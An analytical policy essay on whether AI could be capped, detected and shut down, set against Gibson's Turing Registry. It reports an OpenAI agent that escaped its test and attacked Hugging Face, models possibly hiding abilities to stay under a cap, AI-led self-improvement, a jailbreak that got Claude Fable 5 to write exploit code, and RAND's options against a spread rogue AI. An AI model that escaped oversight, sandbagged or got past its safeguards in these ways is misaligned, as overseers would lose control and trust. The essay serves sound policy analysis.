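Part of the disagreement is about which ability to track. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives an overall best guess of 6.3 times a year, but reports roughly 2.5 to 3.5 on several general tests and more than 10 in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that dropping some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by close to a factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better training data, in which case a government that restricted work on algorithms would miss it.

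Progress doesn't seem regular enough for a legislature to write the decline into the law, say by dividing the cap by three every January. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains at 2023 levels of computation (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the replacement of an older design, the LSTM, by the transformer, on which today's language models are built. The gains were also far smaller at small scale. A scheduled cut would therefore be too harsh in most years and much too mild in the year somebody invented the next transformer. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre would instead let an international agency lower the limit when better algorithms made it necessary. This is more sensible, but the agency would first have to notice the improvement, which its developers might have kept secret.

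### One model, two scores

A limit on tested ability wouldn't become less effective in this way, because it would apply to any model that could do a forbidden task, however little computation the developer used. But the result would depend partly on how the inspector ran the test.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 per cent. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, which has features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Under a law that capped scores at 80 per cent, Astra would have been legal in the Standard harness but illegal in the Provider Adapter harness, with the same weights.

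The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as its like-for-like figure, which is reasonable for comparing companies. An official enforcing a cap would need to know the most that anyone could get out of the model, and nobody can be sure of having found that. A customer might write a better harness a year after the model passed inspection, which would put the unchanged model over the cap. The capability tiers that Mark Pesce proposes in his essay *Turing Police* would face the same difficulty.

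METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust. A month earlier it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A cap at eight hours could use this scale, but the most capable models have already passed the range in which it is reliable.

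A cap that prohibited high-scoring models would also give developers a strong reason to make their models score badly. At present they tune their models and harnesses to score as well as possible, so a regulator who takes their best result is unlikely to underestimate a model by much. Under a cap, the regulator would have to find abilities that the developer, and perhaps the model, was trying to hide.

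An inspector can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and by then somebody may have stolen or published the weights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say they would rather limit capability, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. The two measures work best together, with a computation limit used to decide who may start training and tests used to check whether that limit is still low enough.

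### Where self-improvement begins

The Flatline's rule seems to avoid all this measuring, since Turing would only have to catch an AI trying to make itself smarter. A similar rule appeared in March 2024, when scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines" that AI should never cross. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), says that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".

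They also counted making new systems of similar or greater ability as self-improvement. This closes a gap in the Flatline's version, which might not cover an AI that built a smarter successor without making itself smarter. The phrase "should be able to" is also stricter, because it rules out an AI that could improve itself even if it had never tried. An inspector would therefore again have to test abilities.

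In another respect the Beijing line is much looser, because it makes an exception for human approval without specifying whose approval counts. Wintermute had plenty of human assistance and, from 3Jane, a sort of approval. If a company's own staff can approve, the rule forbids very little. Requiring approval from an outside official would make it a form of licensing. The signatories also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability, which suggests they thought the red line would need a means of enforcement.

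Self-improvement was easier to define in 1984. Programmers have used programs to make better programs for decades, and a compiler, which translates code into a form that a machine can run, often compiles its own next version. Nobody would want to ban that. But Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, and some of that code was presumably used to train the next Claude. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is hard to doubt.

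OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI meant a system that could work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention.

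Both companies could truthfully argue that they are on the right side of the Beijing line, since people direct or supervise the work, but the line depends heavily on what counts as "approval". An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in the training code is doing ordinary engineering. If a model picked the research question, ran the experiments and trained its successor over a weekend, almost anyone would call it self-improvement. In between, a model might run two hundred experiments and recommend one change, and an engineer might explicitly approve it after five minutes because checking it properly would take a month, so the approval would provide little control.

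A law could instead set a percentage limit, such as forbidding AIs to lead more than a quarter of a company's research. Anthropic would have gone from far below this limit to just over it in six months, and would itself have decided what counted as leading.

Some people have nevertheless proposed banning self-improvement outright. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States give China access to the world's supply of computer chips on equal terms. In return, China would agree to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AIs repeatedly build better AIs. The trade makes some diplomatic sense, since each side gives up something the other fears. But negotiators would still have to decide what counts as a violation, such as when a Chinese engineer's use of a coding assistant would break the treaty.

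### MIRI's draft agreement

The most developed proposals for a real cap come from MIRI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that governments might need for a halt and grades each by how ready the technology is. It rates readiness as high for tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and setting a compute threshold, medium for defining a capability threshold, and low for chips that securely report their own location. Most of the plans it compares, including other people's, depend on at least one measure rated low.

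Four months later, Scher and colleagues published the text of an agreement with a commentary on each article. Its aim is to prevent superintelligence, for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. The coalition would also put pressure on states that stayed outside.

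| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

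The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

These limits are very low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so training it again would be illegal. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10<sup>24</sup> line. People could still use them, but the limit on further training would prevent major changes to them. Scher and colleagues defend a cap below the existing frontier by pointing to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. They also want a safety margin, because they expect the same amount of computation to produce more capable models by the time any agreement takes effect.

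To make the limits enforceable, the draft would require countries to track their AI chips. It measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Each country would have 120 days to find its chips and hand over a register of them, which it would then update at least every 90 days. It would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips, and broken chips would count as working until an official had certified their destruction.

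There is a reason for the figure of 16. That many H100s need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring begins, and would need nearly two years to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone cheating with a small hidden cluster could therefore reach the banned level only very slowly.

Inside the declared buildings, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a declared job to check the owner's claims about it. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The owner would have to satisfy the inspector, as in drug approval. An owner like Tessier-Ashpool, with a private mainframe, would be in breach simply for not declaring it.

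### Limits on research

The forbidden level of computation is 100 times the monitored level. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, that gap would close in a little over four years, and at sixfold in about two and a half. After that, anyone could build today's forbidden model with too little computation to require a report. Scher and colleagues accept this reasoning and conclude that a cap on computation won't work for long unless governments also stop the research that makes computation go further. The technical body's director could lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days in an emergency, but Scher and colleagues would rather slow the efficiency gains than keep lowering the thresholds to match them.

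The draft restricts better methods of training general AI, ways of spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips. It also bans funding, teaching or publishing the work it prohibits. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. In the United States, the ban on publishing would conflict with the law on prior restraint.

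This part of the plan deals with self-improvement more neatly than the Beijing statement does. Its ban on a method applies whether a person or an AI finds it, so no one has to decide who was leading the work.

Restrictions on research that weakens the cap would be hard to enforce, because much of that research could be done on clusters too small to require supervision. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed less computing power than 8 H100s. The draft agreement would let anyone own twice that much without supervision, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

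He argues that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need big, visible clusters to find out which are worth having. Few people have the skills, probably tens of thousands at most. He expects most of them to stop if the work became a crime, and guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. For the rest, he lists 28 mechanisms, including paid informants, auditors stationed inside companies, sting operations and lie detectors, which he admits may be unreliable.

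The September 2026 figures bear on Scher's weakest point, the argument from scarce skills, which assumes that people do the research. He expects AI systems to be doing much of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement comes into force, and a copy of an AI is much easier to hide than a well-known scientist. But he notes that intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when applied to AIs than to people.

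### "Unsettlingly authoritarian"

Those objections have come from people who share none of MIRI's premises about central control. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* calls the earlier MIRI paper an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warns that its remedy may do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. It argues that kill switches in chips, compulsory surveillance and central data centres would give governments powers they have never had, and that whoever controlled the system could abuse it or let it decay. The critic prefers voluntary arrangements, such as competing certification firms, liability insurance and open safety research, along with cryptography that would let developers prove compliance without revealing secrets.

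Like Karnow's registry, these arrangements would do little to stop a government or a rich company from building something in private, which is the case MIRI cares about. The critic partly concedes this, allowing that central control would work better in a short, acute crisis. MIRI thinks such a crisis could cause human extinction.

Scher and colleagues grant that states could misuse centralised data centres, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends, but claim that the present course is far worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some nuclear research secret, and that narrow powers, shared control and openness would reduce the risk of abuse.

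The strength of this reply depends on how likely superintelligence is. Somebody who expects it within a few years may well prefer inspectors to a ruler with an obedient superintelligence. To somebody who thinks it is a century away or impossible, MIRI's proposal would bring certain intrusion, in the form of surveillance, to prevent a remote or imaginary danger. The precedent of nuclear inspection doesn't settle much, because there are few reactors and hardly anyone studies them at home. One of the two governments with a veto already watches its scientists closely, and a treaty duty to track AI researchers would give it a respectable reason to watch them more. The draft does at least limit its officials on paper, since the director's emergency changes lapse unless the council approves them.

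### Writing the ban

A government that accepted all of this would still have to define the offence. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) discusses how a law might forbid research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area. Among other things, it suggests making it illegal to conspire to write an AGI, which is nearly the charge against Case. The paper disclaims any knowledge of policy, but questions whether a vague definition would matter. Courts regularly handle vague ideas, such as intent in murder cases.

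A lawyer replies to this in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Her main target is proposals that forbid any AI that could lead to human extinction. A court could apply such a rule only after the extinction, when no courts would be left. She argues that vagueness is tolerable in a murder trial because a wrong verdict is a tragedy for only a few people, and the law survives to do better next time. She also argues that companies exploit vague rules, much as multinationals stay just inside the tax laws while avoiding perhaps 80 per cent of what those laws were meant to achieve. She doubts that humanity can risk an AGI ban that is 80 per cent avoided.

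So she would have the law forbid precursors and punish anyone who produced one, regardless of intent. Nuclear agreements work this way. They limit test explosions and missiles rather than prohibiting weapons that might end civilisation, and inspectors count fissile material against fixed quantities, 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 for highly enriched uranium. For AI, she suggests, only as illustrations, the ability to copy itself without help, to acquire resources on a large scale or to deceive people systematically. She is wary of compute thresholds. She predicts that politicians will choose them because they are easy to measure, and that company lawyers will then find a way to avoid them.

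She is right about outcomes and about the lawyers, but both kinds of precursor are harder to cap than plutonium. Bomb designers can learn to manage with less plutonium, but physics limits how much less, and 8 kilograms has remained a useful figure for decades. No comparable limit is known for training computation, and on the higher estimates a threshold could be out of date before the treaty was ratified. The capabilities she names have the opposite problem. "Systematic deception" will mean the same thing in ten years, but an inspector can't weigh it, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores suggest that a company and a regulator could easily each run an honest test and get different answers.

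MIRI's draft takes something from each side. It defines superintelligence by outcome, as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which is the sort of definition the lawyer objects to. But the definition would hardly matter in practice, because under another clause any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A prosecutor would have to prove how many operations the chips had performed and that nobody had approved them. The developer's intent and the finished model's abilities would be irrelevant, so a laboratory that trained a harmless weather model above the limits without authorisation would be in the same position as one that had tried to build Wintermute.

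## Whether a forbidden AI could be found and shut down

Enforcing a ban on an AI requires finding the AI and stopping it. Gibson's Registry relies on the "shotgun" wired to every AI's forehead, which could work only if the whole AI were on one machine.

### Where a model is

A language model is essentially a large file of weights. To use it, a company loads the file into the memory of a group of AI chips, and each loaded copy is called an *instance*. A popular model may run as thousands of instances at once, in data centres in several countries. If someone destroyed one server, the company's software would send its users to another.

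A trained model's file is easy to hide. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it takes more equipment, but not a data centre. Sixteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the model, and that is the most MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep undeclared. The limit would make secret training very slow, but it would do much less to stop someone from running an existing model.

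An AI agent that has worked on a task for weeks also has notes and records, which are separate from its weights. Erasing them would end that particular agent, much as the Turing police meant to end the Flatline, but the operator could start another from the same weights a minute later.

| Who has the weights | What would stop the model | What would destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | An order to switch off every instance | Deleting every copy, including backups |
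| The developer and its cloud partners | The same order to each company | Deletion by each company, with some way to check |
| A thief, or an AI that has copied itself | Finding the machines that run it | Finding every copy, without a list |
| Anyone who wants them | Nothing practical | Nothing practical |

The nearest modern equivalent of the shotgun is an encryption key. If a developer keeps its weights encrypted, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless at once, wherever it is. But chips normally need the weights decrypted to run the model, so a thief may have taken a copy that doesn't need the key.

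A forbidden AI could not be shut down once its weights were published, because nobody can recall them. The developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use or ban a user, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Ranger added in ITPro that lightweight models already run on phones and laptops. These are weaker than the frontier models of their day, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

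### How long a cap on closed models would hold

A government might decide that it cannot control open-weight models and cap only closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Those developers are few and easy to find. The cap would work only until open-weight models caught up.

To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

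AISI measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

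Suppose a government froze closed models at their level on 1 January 2027. If open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, they would reach that level on the dates in the last column.

| Estimate | Lag | Open models reach the frozen level |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | May 2027 |
| The same, on the stricter test | 6 months | July 2027 |
| AISI, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months | May to August 2027 |
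| Epoch AI, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months | July to August 2027 |
| The two general estimates, doubled | 8 to 12 months | September 2027 to January 2028 |

The last row is there because the general estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests this may be because open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. It also points out that closed laboratories don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead. American government testers at CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

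A capability cap that applied only to closed models would probably be effective for between four months and a year. After that, anyone could download an open model as capable as the best closed model a company could lawfully sell, and developers of open models could lawfully exceed the cap.

The cap might also slow open developers, some of whom train their models partly on the output of closed ones. They would probably still reach a frozen model's level by learning from it, but going further might take longer without a stronger model to copy. AISI also warns that its results don't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

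A cap would hold for longer only if it applied to open-weight developers before they published anything. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but as of August 2026 it didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American law alone would not be enough.

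### A week to find the owner

The agents in *Neuromancer* had to work out whether Wintermute or its owner was behind the plot. In July 2026 investigators had a simpler question to answer, namely whose AI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the dates come from Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*:

- 9 to 13 July: the attack takes place. Reuters dates the intrusion into Hugging Face itself to 11 to 13 July.
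- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses it.
- 18 to 19 July: OpenAI employees begin to see signs that one of their own agents has escaped its test, according to Reuters.
- 20 July: OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.
- 21 July: OpenAI says so publicly.

OpenAI has disputed part of this. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* reports that OpenAI told Reuters the account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but gave no date. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used a talk that OpenAI gave in August to reconstruct what happened inside the company. He concludes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it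 contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation.

Going by these dates, OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to identify its own agents. This was a fairly easy case, because the victim knew about the attack, and the owner had the records and was willing to admit what they showed. A government looking for an AI whose owner denied everything would have much less evidence. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise had to advise an American president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to know who was behind it. Other countries would be unlikely to respond to an escaped AI as they would to an attack by a hostile government.

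Officials also depend heavily on companies to tell them what has happened. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* shows that it may not have been required to. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", which it defines as events such as death or serious harm to health or property. Property here seems to mean physical objects, and this attack didn't damage any. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The Act may not apply at all to a model that its developer has never put on the European market.

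OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, involving its agents and the software registry RubyGems. LawAI finds similar gaps in California's law, under which three of the four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm. LawAI recommends requiring developers to report when an AI attacks another company or evades its developer's controls, even if no one is hurt.

The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI says it has since "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it from research access. The statement doesn't mention deletion, and OpenAI has good reason to keep the model as evidence while it investigates. If OpenAI had refused to take even these steps, a government would have needed legal power to force it to.

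### Recall, fines and deletion

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

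None of these measures would erase a model. A recalled model would disappear from European products, but the developer would still have the weights and could keep selling access elsewhere. If the weights were public, the Commission could fine the developer but could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

The Act's strictest duties may also miss some capable open models, because they apply automatically only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> three years earlier. Only GPT-4 exceeds the threshold, although Kimi scores 148 on Epoch's capability index and GPT-4 scores 126. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone has noticed it.

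American regulators have gone further and ordered companies to destroy models, though much smaller ones. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that the photo app Everalbum had misled customers about its use of face recognition. A settlement required the company to delete some of the customers' pictures and the algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures. A year later, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms it had derived from data a diet app had collected from children without parental permission. The FTC issued a similar order in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops.

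These orders come closest to what the Flatline describes, because the company must delete the model itself. But they are a remedy for misusing people's data, whether or not the model is dangerous, and the FTC reasons that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of something it obtained unlawfully. The agency would have no such grounds against a dangerously capable model trained on properly licensed data. An order also binds only the company in the case and those acting with it, so it does little about copies that strangers hold.

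Neither the Commission nor the FTC appears to have used these powers against a frontier model so far. The Commission has had little time to use them, and LawAI describes OpenAI's report to the AI Office without mentioning any order in response. The US government ordered Claude Fable 5 offline in 2026, but taking a model offline does not delete it.

### Chips with an off switch

A legal order to shut down an AI works only if the owner obeys it, so some researchers have proposed building the restraint into the chips. In one design, each chip would need a licence to do a set amount of work. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new one, which a regulator could refuse to anyone who broke the rules. The regulator wouldn't need to find the forbidden AI, because its chips would stop or slow down by themselves.

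Existing chips don't have this mechanism, and they will go on working for years. Owners also have physical access to their chips and plenty of time to tamper with them. If the mechanism worked well, whoever issued the licences could shut down the computers of a hospital or a rival country, and a thief who stole the issuing keys could license anything. Other countries would be reluctant to buy chips that Washington or Beijing could switch off.

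Closing a data centre requires no new technology. Police can enter the building and turn off the machines, or the electricity company can cut the supply. Either would stop a training run and every instance of the AI in the building, along with any other customers' work. The weights would remain on the disks, which keep their contents without power, and instances elsewhere would keep running. Closing the data centre is still a sensible first step when officials know the address and the AI hasn't spread.

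### Nuclear pulses and a world without the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do if the AI had spread everywhere. Vermeer assumes that the AI can survive without human maintenance and threatens either humanity or the US government's survival. He looks for options that could take effect worldwide and that the United States could carry out quickly by itself.

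One of them resembles Gibson's electromagnetic shotgun, but on a much larger scale. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless metal building reduces the field about tenfold, which would leave 50 volts across the same antenna. Data centres may offer this kind of protection, and nobody can be sure how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

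Each explosion would also cover too little ground. The pulse exceeds 75 per cent of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that the next one depends on.

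The pulses might wreck power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while the AI recovered from backups or kept working through shielded robots. The attack would look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable, and that officials who knew where the AI was might do better to cut the power to a data centre or a region.

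His next option is to shut down the internet, which would stop the AI from spreading and prevent its copies from coordinating. He considers three approaches:

- Stop the big network companies from directing traffic. The US would need control of nearly all of them, and most are probably abroad.
- Shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in America, which makes this more feasible. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a clever AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
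- Disconnect the physical network. With more than a thousand exchange points, over 600 existing or planned undersea cables, satellites and private links, a complete shutdown would be impossible in any useful time.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, public safety services and much of industry would be in serious trouble.

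The last option is to send software after the AI. One kind, which a colleague of Vermeer's calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needed. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would track down the rogue's copies and delete them. It could use whole data centres while the rogue had to scavenge for computers, but it might lose if its makers controlled it tightly, and it might go rogue itself if they gave it as much freedom as its opponent. Vermeer thinks this kind of tool is relatively more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

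He concludes that existing tools may not be effective, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The first conclusion is convincing for the scenario he chose, but that scenario is the hardest one. He deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network. Authorities might need only a warrant and someone to cut the power to shut down an unlicensed model in one company's data centre.

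### Airstrikes on data centres

If an AI that has spread is so hard to destroy, a government that fears one has a strong reason to act before it exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applied this reasoning in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI and limit the computation anyone could use, with no exception for armed forces. They would track every AI chip sold and lower the limit as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

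He thinks that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would most likely kill everyone, so a country that builds one endangers its neighbours as much as itself. A treaty not backed by force would restrain only the countries that chose to keep it, and the most reckless would keep building. He therefore wrote that governments should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban. He later stressed that he meant action by states under a treaty, not violence by individuals.

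Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky asks people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his plan would start a nuclear war. The disagreement is mostly about probabilities, as some invented figures show. Suppose a strike on a data centre had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that killed 2 billion people, for an expected toll of 100 million. If the data centre had a 10 per cent chance of producing an AI that killed all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected toll of leaving it alone would be 800 million, so the strike would be the better choice. The two tolls are equal when the AI risk is 1.25 per cent, and below that the strike is worse.

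The comparison is too favourable to the strike because it assumes that bombing one data centre would remove the danger. The same country might rebuild underground, or another might finish the work. Yudkowsky could reply that the comparison also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The answer depends mainly on the chance that the AI would kill everyone, which neither side can do much to establish.

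Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, extends the fear of surveillance raised by the critic of MIRI's plan. He argues that because people could also train an AI on ordinary processors, governments would end up monitoring all computing and forbidding encryption. This overstates the surveillance needed to detect frontier training, because ordinary processors are so much slower that a secret project would need an enormous, conspicuous building. The objection is stronger against attempts to stop people running a model they already have, which would mean searching private computers.

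Force would also be hardest to use where it is most likely to be needed. The United States and China have most of the large clusters, and neither could bomb the other's without risking nuclear war. A small state with one data centre and no powerful ally would be a much easier target, but it is much less likely to be ahead in AI.

The strike would also have to come early. Until training ends, the finished weights don't exist, and the large cluster producing them is hard to hide or replace. Once the developer has published the weights, bombing the cluster would destroy expensive chips but leave other copies of the weights intact.

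## 2026: a government order takes an AI model offline, and the comparison is tested

In June 2026 the US government took one of the world's most capable AI models offline with a letter to its developer, Anthropic. The company received the letter at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and switched off Claude Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier, for every customer in the world. The model was available again on 1 July. By then the technology writer Mark Pesce had argued that Gibson's Turing Registry was coming into being.

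### From a disclaimer to a licence in ten days

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order didn't forbid anyone to build or sell a covered model, and the same section says that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

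A week later Anthropic released two versions of a single underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government and received approval to release it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

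The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which was based on a copy seen by Bloomberg. Reuters reported that the letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

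The two documents are easier to reconcile legally than politically. The disclaimer covers only its own section of the executive order, and a later clause preserves the powers Congress had already given to government departments. Lutnick relied on one of those, the power to control exports. But until then the administration had been proud of leaving AI companies alone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that in May 2025 the administration announced the end of the Biden government's export rule for AI, saying it would have stifled innovation.

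### Why everyone lost access

The letter took effect immediately and applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The letter had not told it to switch anything off, and Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

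Officials may have wanted this result. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. But InfoQ (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the safety problem and that Fable would go "back into general release" as soon as possible.

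The safety problem was a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The two reasons would be connected if a foreign service could use the jailbreak, but Lutnick didn't explain in the letter how the models would help one.

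Anthropic thought the discovery was trivial. When it repeated the work, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter in its support. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could easily get elsewhere.

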